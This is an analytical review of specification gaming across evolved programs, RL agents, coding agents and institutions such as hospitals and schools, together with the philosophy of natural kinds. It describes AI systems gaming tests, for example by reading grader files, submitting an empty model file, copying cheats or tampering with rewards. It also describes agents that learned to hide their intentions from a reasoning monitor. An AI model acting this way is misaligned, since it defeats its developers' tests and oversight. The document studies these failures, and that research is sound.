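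Mihnea Moldoveanu thinks the important factor is that agents often know more about the task than the people who reward them. He imagines a saleswoman whose commission rises from 10% to 15% and then 20% as her sales in a quarter pass one and two million dollars. By moving four million dollars of annual sales into one quarter, she earns $650,000 instead of $400,000. John and colleagues agree that differences in knowledge matter but say that agents need no sophistication when selection produces the behavior. They add that even in social and economic cases, passive selection may often describe events better than scheming does.

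A harder problem for the theory is its flexibility. John and colleagues say that a proxy fails only relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent. A peacock's extravagant tail may be a failed proxy if the peahen's goal is healthy offspring, but it works well if her goal is sons who attract mates. Someone who chooses the goal after seeing the result can therefore find proxy failure almost anywhere. Institutions are a better test of the theory than peacocks because officials usually announce what a target is for before anyone tries to meet it.

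The reply also distinguishes closed failure, in which a proxy gets worse because people or processes optimize it, from open failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with. Only closed failures support the general view. Hospital death rates were an open failure because they were a weak measure of the quality of care even before anyone published them. If surgeons then refused high-risk patients to protect their figures, as anecdotal reports suggest some did, that was a closed failure.

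### Deliberate gaming and selection without knowledge

An institution can game a target in two ways. People who know the target's purpose may deliberately meet the target without serving that purpose, or the institution may keep and spread whatever practices produce good figures, without anyone intending to game the target.

A simple model suggests how much the second process could have contributed in England. Suppose that 10 of 100 hospitals manipulate their figures. Each year the government replaces the managers of the ten lowest-scoring hospitals, all of them honest, with people who manipulate figures at the same rate as the managers of the other 90. The number of gaming hospitals then grows by a ninth each year, even though no individual manager starts gaming. After four years there are 15, and after ten years 29. The star ratings were only a few years old when Bevan and Hood wrote, and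 the ambulance figures jumped within about a year of becoming a key target. Replacing managers would have been far too slow to cause that jump, so people must have changed their behaviour.

Much of that change was deliberate. People who alter answer sheets do so on purpose, and a hospital that brings in extra staff for the week of a check knows when the check will be. But auditors who examined waiting lists also found junior staff following established procedures that were wrong. Such a procedure can survive because the figures look good, even if the clerk who applies it isn't trying to game the target.

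The teachers and ambulance managers resemble coding agents such as o3, which could recognise that its user would not have wanted what it did. But a manager may keep a job by meeting a target, while an agent that has finished training gets no reward for its score. Bevan and Hood also describe how honest managers learn that they lose out by not gaming targets, and begin to do it too. Vaid's agents similarly copied a teammate's cheat that was marked as accepted in the record.

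The clerk's procedure is closer to the programs that GenProg evolved, or to a habit that RL reinforces, because the score keeps it in place, not anyone's understanding of it. Most of the evidence from Chicago and England is about deliberate gaming, so it can't establish much about optimizers that work this way.

Some remedies work on both institutions and artificial systems. Bevan and Hood recommend making the timing and method of checks less predictable, auditing the data and sending inspectors in person. Ofria randomised his test inputs for much the same reason, and then monitored the replication that mattered. But Burns's remedy of shared goals only works with agents that can have goals.

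Different findings in Chicago would have counted against the general view. If cheating had been equally common whatever the stakes, pressure on the score could not have been the cause. If there had been almost no cheating even when the stakes were high and answers were easy to alter, understanding the purpose of a test would have been enough to protect it, and the view would not have held for every optimizer. John and colleagues could still have said that some other force had held the pressure back, but that defence would be fair only if they had specified the force and its strength before seeing the results.

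Bevan and Hood compare reported waiting times across the four parts of the United Kingdom, but not how often hospitals falsified them. Comparing falsification rates could have better tested whether the star ratings led English hospitals to misreport. If auditors had found as much deliberate misreporting in Scotland and Wales, where managers had much less to lose, the star ratings could not explain the misreporting in England.

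## How the mechanisms compare across the cases

Hospital managers and falling creatures both earned good scores without doing what the scores were meant to reward, but in very different ways. The table compares all eight cases, using one exploit or group of exploits from each.

| Case | Where the flaw lay | What first produced the exploit | What kept it | Did the system represent the designer's intent? | Did it carry over to new tasks? | Remedy |
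|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | Score, combined with an upright start | Random mutation | Selection | No | Not tested | Letting bodies settle before scoring |
| Layzell's radio circuits | Score and a 2-millisecond test | Random changes to switches | Selection | No | Unlikely, as they needed nearby computers | None reported |
| Avida organisms that halted | Test that reused its inputs | Random mutation | Passing the filter, then copying faster | No | Not to new input numbers | Tracking replication in the main environment |
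| CoastRunners boat | Score, combined with the course layout | Exploratory steering | Reward-driven updates | No | Not reported | None reported |
| Q*bert's blinking platforms | Bug in the game | Random noise in the network's weights | Selection | No | Often failed even in the same game | None reported |
| GenProg's false repairs | Weak tests and faulty test scripts | Random edits | Passing the tests | No | Each patch fitted one program | Better tests, which left no correct repairs |
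| Coding agents | Weak checks and readable grader files | Knowledge from text, and reading the task's files | Reasoning within the task, perhaps with a trained habit | Often | Yes | Protecting the files; instructions, for most models |
| Hospitals and schools | Cut-offs, and figures that staff could alter | Knowledge of how the figures were made | Rewards, penalties and routine | Usually | Probably, but not measured | Supervised retests exposed altered answers |

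### What changes with the optimizer

Where the flaw lies has little to do with the kind of optimizer. GenProg's deletions and a coding agent's empty file both passed weak checks. The Avida organisms and the hospitals that brought in extra staff for the week of measurement both benefited from predictable checks. None of the eight cases depended on a learned judge, but several related ones did, with various optimizers. RL and best-of-n sampling both overoptimized reward models, and an evolutionary search filled Rainbow Teaming's archive with prompts that fooled a classifier.

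The cases differ in where the exploit came from, what kept it and whether the system represented the designer's intent, and these differences occur together. In the six cases from evolution and RL, chance or exploration produced the exploit, a score kept it, and nothing in the system represented what the designer wanted. In the other two, people or language models could use what they knew about tests. Eight cases, five of them evolutionary, can't show which difference matters most. FunSearch and CUDA-L1 help separate the differences because in both, a language model used its knowledge of code to propose exploits, which selection or RL then kept.

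Gaming carries over to new tasks most clearly in coding agents, perhaps partly because a single set of weights handles every task. Dharna and colleagues recount how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model learned to steer the story towards a wedding party on every fiction prompt that people tried. Christiano suggested that the reward model rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. This explanation doesn't require the language model to have reasoned about being scored.

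Exploits that depend on one environment are less likely to carry over to others. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber used an evolution strategy to train a controller inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. In some attempts, the controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters in the imitation from firing. This exploit worked only because the network predicted the game wrongly in unfamiliar situations, so it would have failed in the real game.

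Training on easy exploits can also make a model more likely to find harder ones. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models on increasingly gameable tasks. Success at the easier kinds of gaming made later exploitation more likely, and in some cases a model tampered with its reward without having been trained on doing so.

### Gaming in training and gaming in use

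Evolution and RL need scores from earlier attempts to produce an exploit. On Q*bert, the search could favour the blinking platforms only after some variant of the network had earned points from them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's first submission was already an exploit, an empty file in place of a trained model. It had no earlier scores from the exploit to learn from, and its weights did not change during the task. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, it had read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never loaded the model.

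The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates reward hacking in training from reward hacking during use, when the model's parameters are fixed but it adapts to the text in its context. *COBALT* (2026) calls the second kind "in-context reward hacking".

It is less obvious what the optimizer is when the weights are fixed. At least three processes could qualify.

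A coding agent's cycle of writing, testing and revising is a small search much like GenProg's, except that the agent's working text stores the results and a language model proposes the changes. Suppose that one of ten visible tests expects a wrong answer. Correct code passes nine tests, while code with a special case for the faulty test passes all ten. An agent that keeps whichever version passes the most tests will end up with the special case. *COBALT* studied this situation by giving models faulty tests that they could not alter. Even the latest models showed considerable gaming, and training on examples with faulty feedback only partly reduced it.

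That cycle can't explain R1-Zero's empty file, because the model received no test results before submitting it. The checking script could affect the model's behaviour only through what the model inferred from reading it. If the model's written reasoning is a fair guide, the optimization happened within that reasoning, where the model chose a submission by predicting whether it would pass, whereas evolution selects using actual scores.

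The third possible optimizer is the RL algorithm that trained the agent. Gui's agents searched for existing fixes even though Gui had removed them from the project's history. They may have learned to do this from training tasks where such fixes could be found. If so, the scores that led them to search came from those tasks, not from Gui's test.

Experiments could distinguish these explanations. Hiding all test results until the end would stop an agent from revising its code to fit them, and hiding the checking script would stop it from reading the script to predict the outcome. A habit from training could persist despite both changes. In Thaman's log-searching task, o3 solved the problem honestly once it could no longer access the file containing the answers. This doesn't rule out a habit, because an agent that habitually looks for answers would also have to work honestly if it found none.

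Thaman also gave agents chains of up to seven connected tasks. Cheating rose sharply at five tasks, the shortest length that required a step agents couldn't check for themselves. That fits an agent that responds to its situation, though a trained habit could also depend on uncertainty. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the jump may come from a handful of runs.

Training and reasoning probably both contribute in most cases. Training gives the agent its abilities and perhaps a tendency to take shortcuts, and the agent then finds a particular shortcut by reasoning during the task. Someone testing a finished agent has less control than Sims, who could change the score that shaped his creatures. The tester can change the agent's opportunities and instructions but not its training.

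### Three classifications of the same exploits

The boat in the lagoon and the evolved radio look different under each of three published classifications. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the relationship between a measure and a goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus some error, so selecting high scores also selects large errors. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.
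- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low, for example, in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal:** the regulator, meaning whoever uses the measure, intervenes in a way that breaks the link. Building many windmills in one place can change the winds that made the place attractive.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, causes the failure.

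*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

The boat fits the extremal variant if points normally rise with progress along the course, because that relationship failed in the lagoon. But Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant includes "cobra effects", in which a regulator creates an incentive and an agent responds by pushing up the measure. The name comes from a story in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If the trained boat counts as an agent with a goal, its circling is also a cobra effect.

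The radio's score depended on the signal reaching the detector, whether that signal came from the circuit or from a nearby computer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored additional cause. They treat it as regressional if the extra cause varies like the error the regulator assumed, and as extremal if it does not. Bird and Layzell did not report the measurements needed to decide between the two.

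These difficulties support an objection in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post about an earlier version of the scheme. The post points out that the adversarial variant is defined in terms of agents and the others mostly in terms of statistics, and calls "adversarial" too broad to be very useful. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the four variants as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its mechanism, not just of a failed measure.

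Dharna and colleagues divide exploits by whether the flaw lay in the objective or in the environment. They place the boat under flawed objectives and the radio under flawed environments. Both placements are debatable. The boat's exploit depended on a feature of the environment, a lagoon with reappearing targets. The objective in Layzell's radio experiment was also flawed, because the score rewarded amplitude even when the output was noise.

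The same behaviour can count as an environmental weakness or a flawed reward, depending on how researchers fix it. In early experiments with the StarCraft battles, RL agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's own, fairly competent AI then took over their units and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environmental weakness because the researchers changed how the boundary worked. They say it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalized the agents for handing over control. The division is therefore more useful for planning repairs than for explaining causes.

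Wang and colleagues' survey, published in April 2026, sorts exploits into four levels:

| Level | What the exploit targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface qualities that tend to go with high scores | Padding an answer to make it longer |
| Representation | The evaluator's inability to tell a shortcut from real work | Inventing reasoning to support a guessed answer |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses in a particular judge | Writing text that manipulates a model acting as judge |
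| Environment | The tools, tests and records used in evaluation | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |

The boat belongs at the feature level, since hitting targets usually goes with racing well. The radio fits the representation level best, because the detector could not distinguish a received signal from a generated one. Dharna and colleagues use the radio to illustrate a flawed environment, and it did depend on the laboratory, but the circuit did not alter the equipment that tested it. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object fits the environment level, where Wang and colleagues list tricks with camera angles, although Dharna and colleagues put it under flawed objectives.

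Wang and colleagues also expect exploits to escalate through the levels as models become more capable. They developed the scheme for large models, and it does not describe the older cases well. Random edits produced a program that deleted its test's target files, an environment-level exploit by one of the simplest optimizers among the recorded cases. What a system can change may matter as much as how capable it is. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses six categories, including sycophancy, reward tampering and deception, and warns that their order is not a scale of severity or sophistication.

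None of these schemes sorts systems mainly by whether they game the score they were trained on or a new test. Wang and colleagues would give R1-Zero's empty file the same label whether RL had rewarded that exact trick or the model had worked it out from the checking script. A developer would need to know which had happened before deciding whether to repair the training tasks.

### Remedies for any optimizer

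Closing a loophole can stop an exploit however it arose, because the exploit no longer improves the score. One RL controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. Researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it then kept the plasma stable without them. Thaman's changes to the coding agents' environment worked in a similar way. Stricter boundaries around the grader cut the exploit rate by 41.5%, and restricting access to files cut it by 36.9%. If those effects were independent, the two measures together would cut the rate by about 63%. Thaman's full set of changes, which also randomized intermediate outputs and checked individual steps, cut it by 87.7%.

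When an exploit is blocked, the outcome depends on what else the optimizer can find. Sims's creatures began to hop and shuffle, and Thaman's agents completed about as many tasks as before. But GenProg was left with no patches, because its edits rarely included a correct repair.

A new exploit may also replace one that has been blocked. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to carry a wall away across an endless plain. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders learned to push ramps out through its walls, and the seekers learned to ride on boxes to reach the hiders' shelters. Ofria's organisms likewise moved from halting during the test to performing tasks only some of the time.

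Closing a loophole changes an evolving population more than it changes an agent that has finished training. When Sims changed his scoring, selection stopped favouring bodies that fell, so they disappeared from later populations. Moving a grader's files does not change a coding agent's weights, and the agent may still look for files elsewhere.

Some remedies make the score harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues report that combining several reward models substantially reduced overoptimization under both best-of-n sampling and PPO. This probably works because an answer that exploits errors peculiar to one model will often not score well on the others. The benefit under two such different methods is good evidence that part of the problem lay in the reward model.

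Examining how a system earned its score can also reveal specification gaming in any optimizer. Layzell did this with an oscilloscope, and Thaman with a log of the files that agents opened.

### Remedies that depend on language

Instructions work only on systems that can interpret them, such as the coding agents that Roth and colleagues warned not to use planted solutions. Such systems can also misread instructions, as when GLM-5.2 ran scripts from a folder it had been told not to read. Hospital managers can find similar gaps in the wording of a target.

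Coding agents may also write down their reasoning, which gives researchers evidence they couldn't get from a circuit. One agent in Thaman's study wrote that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the code much faster. But some exploits came without such a statement, so a monitor that relied on these statements would have missed those exploits.

Quan and colleagues tested how well language models could recognize reward hacking in 5,021 written responses and records of agents' actions. The best models were right more than 93% of the time overall. But on two collections of longer tasks involving tools, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest. Those tasks most resemble the work of coding agents, though the collections also differed from the rest in other ways, such as length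 and the mix of exploits.

Seeing the reasoning did not always help detectors spot hacking. Quan and colleagues measured the chance that a detector would rate a random example of hacking as more suspicious than a random clean one. When they removed the reasoning, that chance rose from 77.9% to 84.9% for one small model but fell from 97.7% to 95.0% for a stronger one.

Comparing several sessions at once may make exploits easier to detect. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding sessions covering 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% on detection when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. The models had more trouble with exploits that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code.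 Human reviewers did well on both.

Using a model's reasoning as a training signal can make that reasoning less informative. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with coding agents in which a monitor with access to the agents' reasoning caught more reward hacking than one with access only to their actions. But when the researchers made the monitor part of training, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of their reasoning while continuing to exploit the task. Because the monitor now affected the score, RL favoured exploits that it could not detect.

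## Designer intent, and whether specification gaming is one kind of failure

Whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer wanted, so the same training, score and behaviour could be a success for one designer and a failure for another. Krakovna and colleagues note that researchers who use Atari games to test RL algorithms don't mind if an agent exploits a loophole. These researchers want to know whether the algorithm can find ways to raise the score, so an exploit is a good sign for them, but it is a failure for someone who needs Lego blocks stacked.

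If designers' intent determines what counts as specification gaming, the cases may have little else in common. This would weaken the view that they are one kind of failure, and studying evolved creatures that fall over may teach us nothing about coding agents.

### Surprises that designers welcomed

In 2016, AlphaGo astonished Go experts with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. But AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its developers wanted, so even a move this strange could not earn reward against their intent.

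Surprise is therefore a poor test for gaming. Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Their collection puts some similar surprises in opposite categories. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. In another, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The objects always alternated, so the best networks ignored the objects and did the reverse of whatever had last earned a reward.

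Both systems relied on a regular pattern in the test. Lehman and colleagues list the step counter as a valid solution and the alternating networks as the result of a misspecified fitness function. The team that evolved the networks was studying learning, and the networks had avoided the need to learn. The team that evolved the step counter only wanted organisms that followed the trail. But a counter is presumably useless on a trail of a different length, so a researcher who wanted organisms that could follow any trail might have called it an exploit.

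Dharna and colleagues include a similar case among their success stories. Meta's AI system Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move. Its developers set it up to send messages that matched its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, says that when Cicero planned to betray a player, it stopped writing to them. Afterwards it would often apologise for not having seen a message in time, and the player would often forgive it. He says Cicero's honesty had a strategic purpose, since players can lose others' trust by lying. If so, its silence was good play, but if the developers had wanted honesty for its own sake, the silence would have followed their rule as written while defeating its purpose.

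### Similar behaviour in different categories

The robots that moved without using their feet are the clearest example of inconsistent classification. Lehman and colleagues count the six-legged robot's elbow-walking as a legitimate solution, but Dharna and colleagues liken it to the humanoid's hip-gliding, which they treat as an exploit. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both surveys, so the inconsistency is not simply due to separate groups of researchers having different standards.

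The change matters because this pair is part of the evidence for the claim that evolution and RL discover similar exploits. If elbow-walking was a legitimate solution, the pair shows only that both methods can find a surprising gait.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the elbow-walking gait, found that the arm could force its gripper open by hitting a box in a certain way, so that the gripper held the box. The paper lists this among the exploited bugs because the researchers had meant the gripper to stay shut. If the researchers had wanted a robot that could cope with damage, as the elbow-walking team did, this would have been an excellent result.

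Other disputes are only about the type of exploit, which can depend partly on what the designers did after the agents had finished training. The StarCraft agents that ran out of their field of control would have been classified differently if the designers had chosen a different fix. Dharna and colleagues write that the hide-and-seek agents that ran away with a wall could have been classified under either weak environments or flawed rewards, because the researchers changed both.

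The disagreements show that a count of exploits, or a claim that two optimizers share an exploit, can depend on an unstated judgement about what the designer intended. They don't prove that gaming is merely a matter of opinion, because both surveys present their categories as rough and neither measured how often independent readers would agree.

### Replacing intent with a true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, put a second score in place of intent. They call it the true reward, and call the score that the optimizer works on the proxy. A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

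J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average totals a policy earns under the first and second rewards. The two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders. Whether such a pair exists depends on the environment and the set of policies being considered.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic.

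| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |

A robot that switches from the first policy to the second gains a point of proxy reward but loses a point of true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

A second example shows that whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the owner's values. Suppose the proxy gives one point for every clean room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This pair is unhackable. Changing only the kitchen's value, from 2 to 3, makes the pair hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen alone scores 1 and is worth 3.

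The definition assumes that one true reward can give every policy a value. Someone has to choose that reward, as Pan and colleagues did for their simulated tasks, and other people may reject the choice, but they can see what they are disagreeing about. For example, if the true reward and the proxy are both given for winning at Go, they rank all policies identically, so no move can count as hacking.

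Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about how an optimizer gets from one policy to another. Their definition therefore applies equally to evolution, RL and any other search, which seems to favour the general view. But it only covers whether gaming is possible. They stress that a hackable pair of reward functions is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflicting policy has a high true reward and a very low proxy reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to result from optimizing for clean dishes.

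The definition becomes stricter still if policies can include random choices. Suppose the owner again values each room at 1, and the proxy gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, this pair of rewards is unhackable. But a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher and the true reward ranks the second higher, so the pair is now hackable.

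Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable. When every randomized policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one treats all policies as equal. Limiting the policies to those that score close to the best possible does not help. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that don't depend on earlier history.

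Nearly every practical score is therefore hackable, so a designer can't use the definition to identify which ones are likely to cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could weight conflicts by how likely an optimizer is to encounter the policies involved. That would be more useful, but the probabilities would depend on the optimizer, because mutations, exploratory actions and a language model's first attempts make different policies likely.

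### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that a better reward would not have prevented. An agent was correctly rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert agent visited them in that order, and the learning agent found that following the expert earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The trained agent followed the new agent, even though it could observe that it was getting negative reward.

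This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not want. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the expert" led to the same behaviour in training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Specification gaming produces a high score and a bad outcome, but here the score was low too, so anyone watching the score would have noticed the failure.

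It can also happen without any rewards. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they gave it expressions with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

A coding agent's behaviour can be both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Suppose RL trains an agent only on tasks with sound tests. An agent that aims to solve the problem and one that aims to pass the tests would earn the same reward. If the agent learns the second aim and later meets a faulty test, it may write incorrect code to pass it. This is goal misgeneralisation with respect to the training reward and specification gaming with respect to the new test. The training reward was already correct, so the developer would instead need training tasks in which the two aims lead to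 different behaviour.

### What makes a group a natural kind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. Zinc is a standard example, while culinary vegetables are not a natural kind. Findings about some members of a natural kind must also hold for others. For example, if one pure sample of zinc melts at 420°C, so will the next. This is not enough to make a group a natural kind, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

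The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade as an example of a category that fails this test, because the name covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade geologists had tested happened to be jadeite, their results would give them no good reason to expect the same of nephrite. Critics who argue that specification gaming has several separate mechanisms are in effect claiming that it, too, is one name for different things.

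But members of a kind need not share one defining property. Richard Boyd proposed that some kinds, such as biological species, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Members of a species resemble one another partly because they interbreed and face similar selection, but an individual may lack any one of the typical features.

Some properties of exploits cluster in this way. Exploits are often easier to reach than the intended solution, and they often stop working when the conditions of the test change, as happened with the halting organisms and the altered scores in Chicago. This happens because an exploit earns its score from some feature of the test other than the intended outcome. But solutions that do the intended task can be fragile too. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit, evolved by Adrian Thompson, that correctly told two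 frequencies apart but worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on peculiarities of one chip. And not every exploit is fragile, since the boat's would keep working for as long as the targets reappeared.

Boyd's account also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver doubts that nature alone settles this, because where one mechanism ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention. Selection among mutants and a manager's plan to meet a target are the same mechanism if we describe both as "whatever raises the score spreads", but different mechanisms if we describe how each produces a new behaviour. The dispute over proxy failure in institutions, brains and animals depended on much the same choice of description.

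### One function, many mechanisms

Defenders of the general view can reply that a kind may be defined by what its members do, however they do it. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, although their brains are very different, so pain is unlikely to be a single physical state. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the everyday example of mousetraps, which can work in many ways as long as they catch mice.

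Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. People can pay with strings of wampum beads, dollar bills or signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Yet Gresham's law, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good", may be true of payments in general. If so, economists can apply some of what they learn from one form of money to another without knowing what either is made of.

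"Weed" and "poison" are better comparisons for specification gaming, because both words describe a thing's relation to something else. A weed is a plant that grows where someone doesn't want it, so a poppy can be a weed in a wheat field but not in a garden. Whether a substance is a poison depends on the dose and the body that receives it, not on anyone's wishes. Gaming is like a weed because the designer's intent helps to define it. But once that intent is fixed, whether a behaviour scores well and defeats it is as much a matter of fact as whether a dose is fatal.

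Poisons also show how a relational group can support some inferences and not others. Carbon monoxide takes the place of oxygen in the blood, while cyanide stops cells from using oxygen. A toxicologist who knows only that a patient has been exposed to a poison can sensibly move them away from the source, but can't choose an antidote, because one that binds cyanide will not remove carbon monoxide.

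*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) argues that philosophers had not followed the implications of multiple realisation far enough. In Kim's view, a thing's scientific kind depends on what it can cause, and different physical mechanisms can cause different things. If human pain and octopus pain work through different mechanisms, a science of pain in general may be impossible, though there could be one for each type of nervous system. *Emergence Unscathed* (McClamrock) rejects Kim's conclusion that categories covering different mechanisms, as pain would here, can't be proper scientific kinds.

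Lawrence Shapiro's version of the objection is easier to test. Shapiro argues that if two mechanisms differ in ways that matter to their function, few laws will apply to both, and those that do will be "numbingly dull". All mousetraps can catch mice, but we learn almost nothing about mousetraps from this. Similarly, "an optimizer can game a score that differs from the designer's intent" is true of every optimizer, but it follows almost directly from the definition. The general view needs at least one generalisation that doesn't follow from the meaning of the words.

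### What carries over between optimizers

The evidence supports some such generalisations but not others.

| Finding | Where researchers observed it | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the search method does not remove exploits that are easy to reach | Program repair, reward models | Yes, in the few direct comparisons |
| Fixing a flaw stops an exploit, but another may replace it | Evolution, RL, coding agents | Yes, though a replacement is not inevitable |
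| More capable systems game more | RL in simulated tasks | Not consistently |
| Explaining what is wanted reduces gaming | Most of the coding agents tested | Only to systems that can interpret the explanation |
| Learning to cheat leads to unrelated misbehaviour | Language models | Nobody has reported it in evolution |

The finding about easily reached exploits is informative because it could have been false. Evolution might have avoided the false repairs that random search found, and best-of-n sampling might not have overoptimized the reward models that misled RL. The finding is also useful, because if a few thousand random candidates include an exploit that scores well, a designer has good reason to fix the test before spending money on a stronger optimizer. But finding no exploit among those candidates would not prove the test safe. Only one of the evolution strategies found the blinking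 platforms in Q*bert, and random search would be very unlikely to write a kernel that delays its work until the timer stops.

Optimizers find a new exploit after a repair often enough that designers should plan for it. In one of Lehman and colleagues' examples, William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with an energy model supplied by physicists. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, it found another low-energy result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The hide-and-seek agents followed a similar pattern, but Sims's creatures did not. These cases therefore support only the modest conclusion that a repair should be followed by another check, whatever the optimizer.

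The evidence for the claim about capability is weaker. Larger networks often did worse on the true reward in Pan and colleagues' simulations, but studies of language models found no consistent relationship between capability and specification gaming. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more tasks as intended, and training can discourage it from using the exploits it finds.

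The last two findings in the table depend on an understanding of language, so there is no reason to expect them in evolved circuits or game-playing agents.

On this evidence, specification gaming as a whole is closer to "poison" than to zinc or jade. The category offers some guidance on where to look and what to repair, but most of the detailed findings apply to one or the other of two narrower groups: exploits that a score reinforced after they had occurred, and exploits that a system chose by predicting the score.

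These groups overlap, as the two minerals called jade do not, because a coding agent may combine a habit from training with reasoning about a new task. Research on the falling creatures and circling boats could help explain how the agent acquired the habit, but not how it understood the task.

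## Collections of anecdotes and the missing denominator

Several optimizers have gamed their scores, but these cases alone do not show how often any of them does so. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, the number of runs or tasks in which gaming could have occurred, and most of the older cases reach readers through collections that leave it out. Sometimes the number is available, as in Layzell's experiment, where ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators and some other circuits seem to have amplified radio signals. But Krakovna's list, as quoted by the website Boing Boing, mentions only an algorithm that should have built an oscillator "but instead makes a radio". Dharna and colleagues also leave out the ten successes, so their readers could easily think the whole search failed.

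### How the collections came about

Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists on digital evolution for anecdotes about surprises, not specifically about gaming, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. They called the result a "greatest hits" collection, and the researchers behind each chosen story became co-authors. The paper has 27 titled entries, some with more than one story. Eleven concern misspecified fitness functions or exploited bugs, and the rest describe legitimate solutions, evolved art and design, and parallels with biology.

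Krakovna started her list in 2018 by merging several earlier ones, including those of Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. It began with 30 examples and later gained 20 more through a public form. She keeps only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This rule suits a list of examples, but it excludes every agent that did the task properly or failed in an ordinary way.

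Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and their first example was hacking a reward function. They posted the call on social media and wrote to researchers they thought might have a good story. They took 10 of their 26 anecdotes from public sources and count the other 16 as new, though for some of the 16 only the first-hand account is new. The 16 include the hallucinated Oracle, which Klissarov and colleagues had described in 2023.

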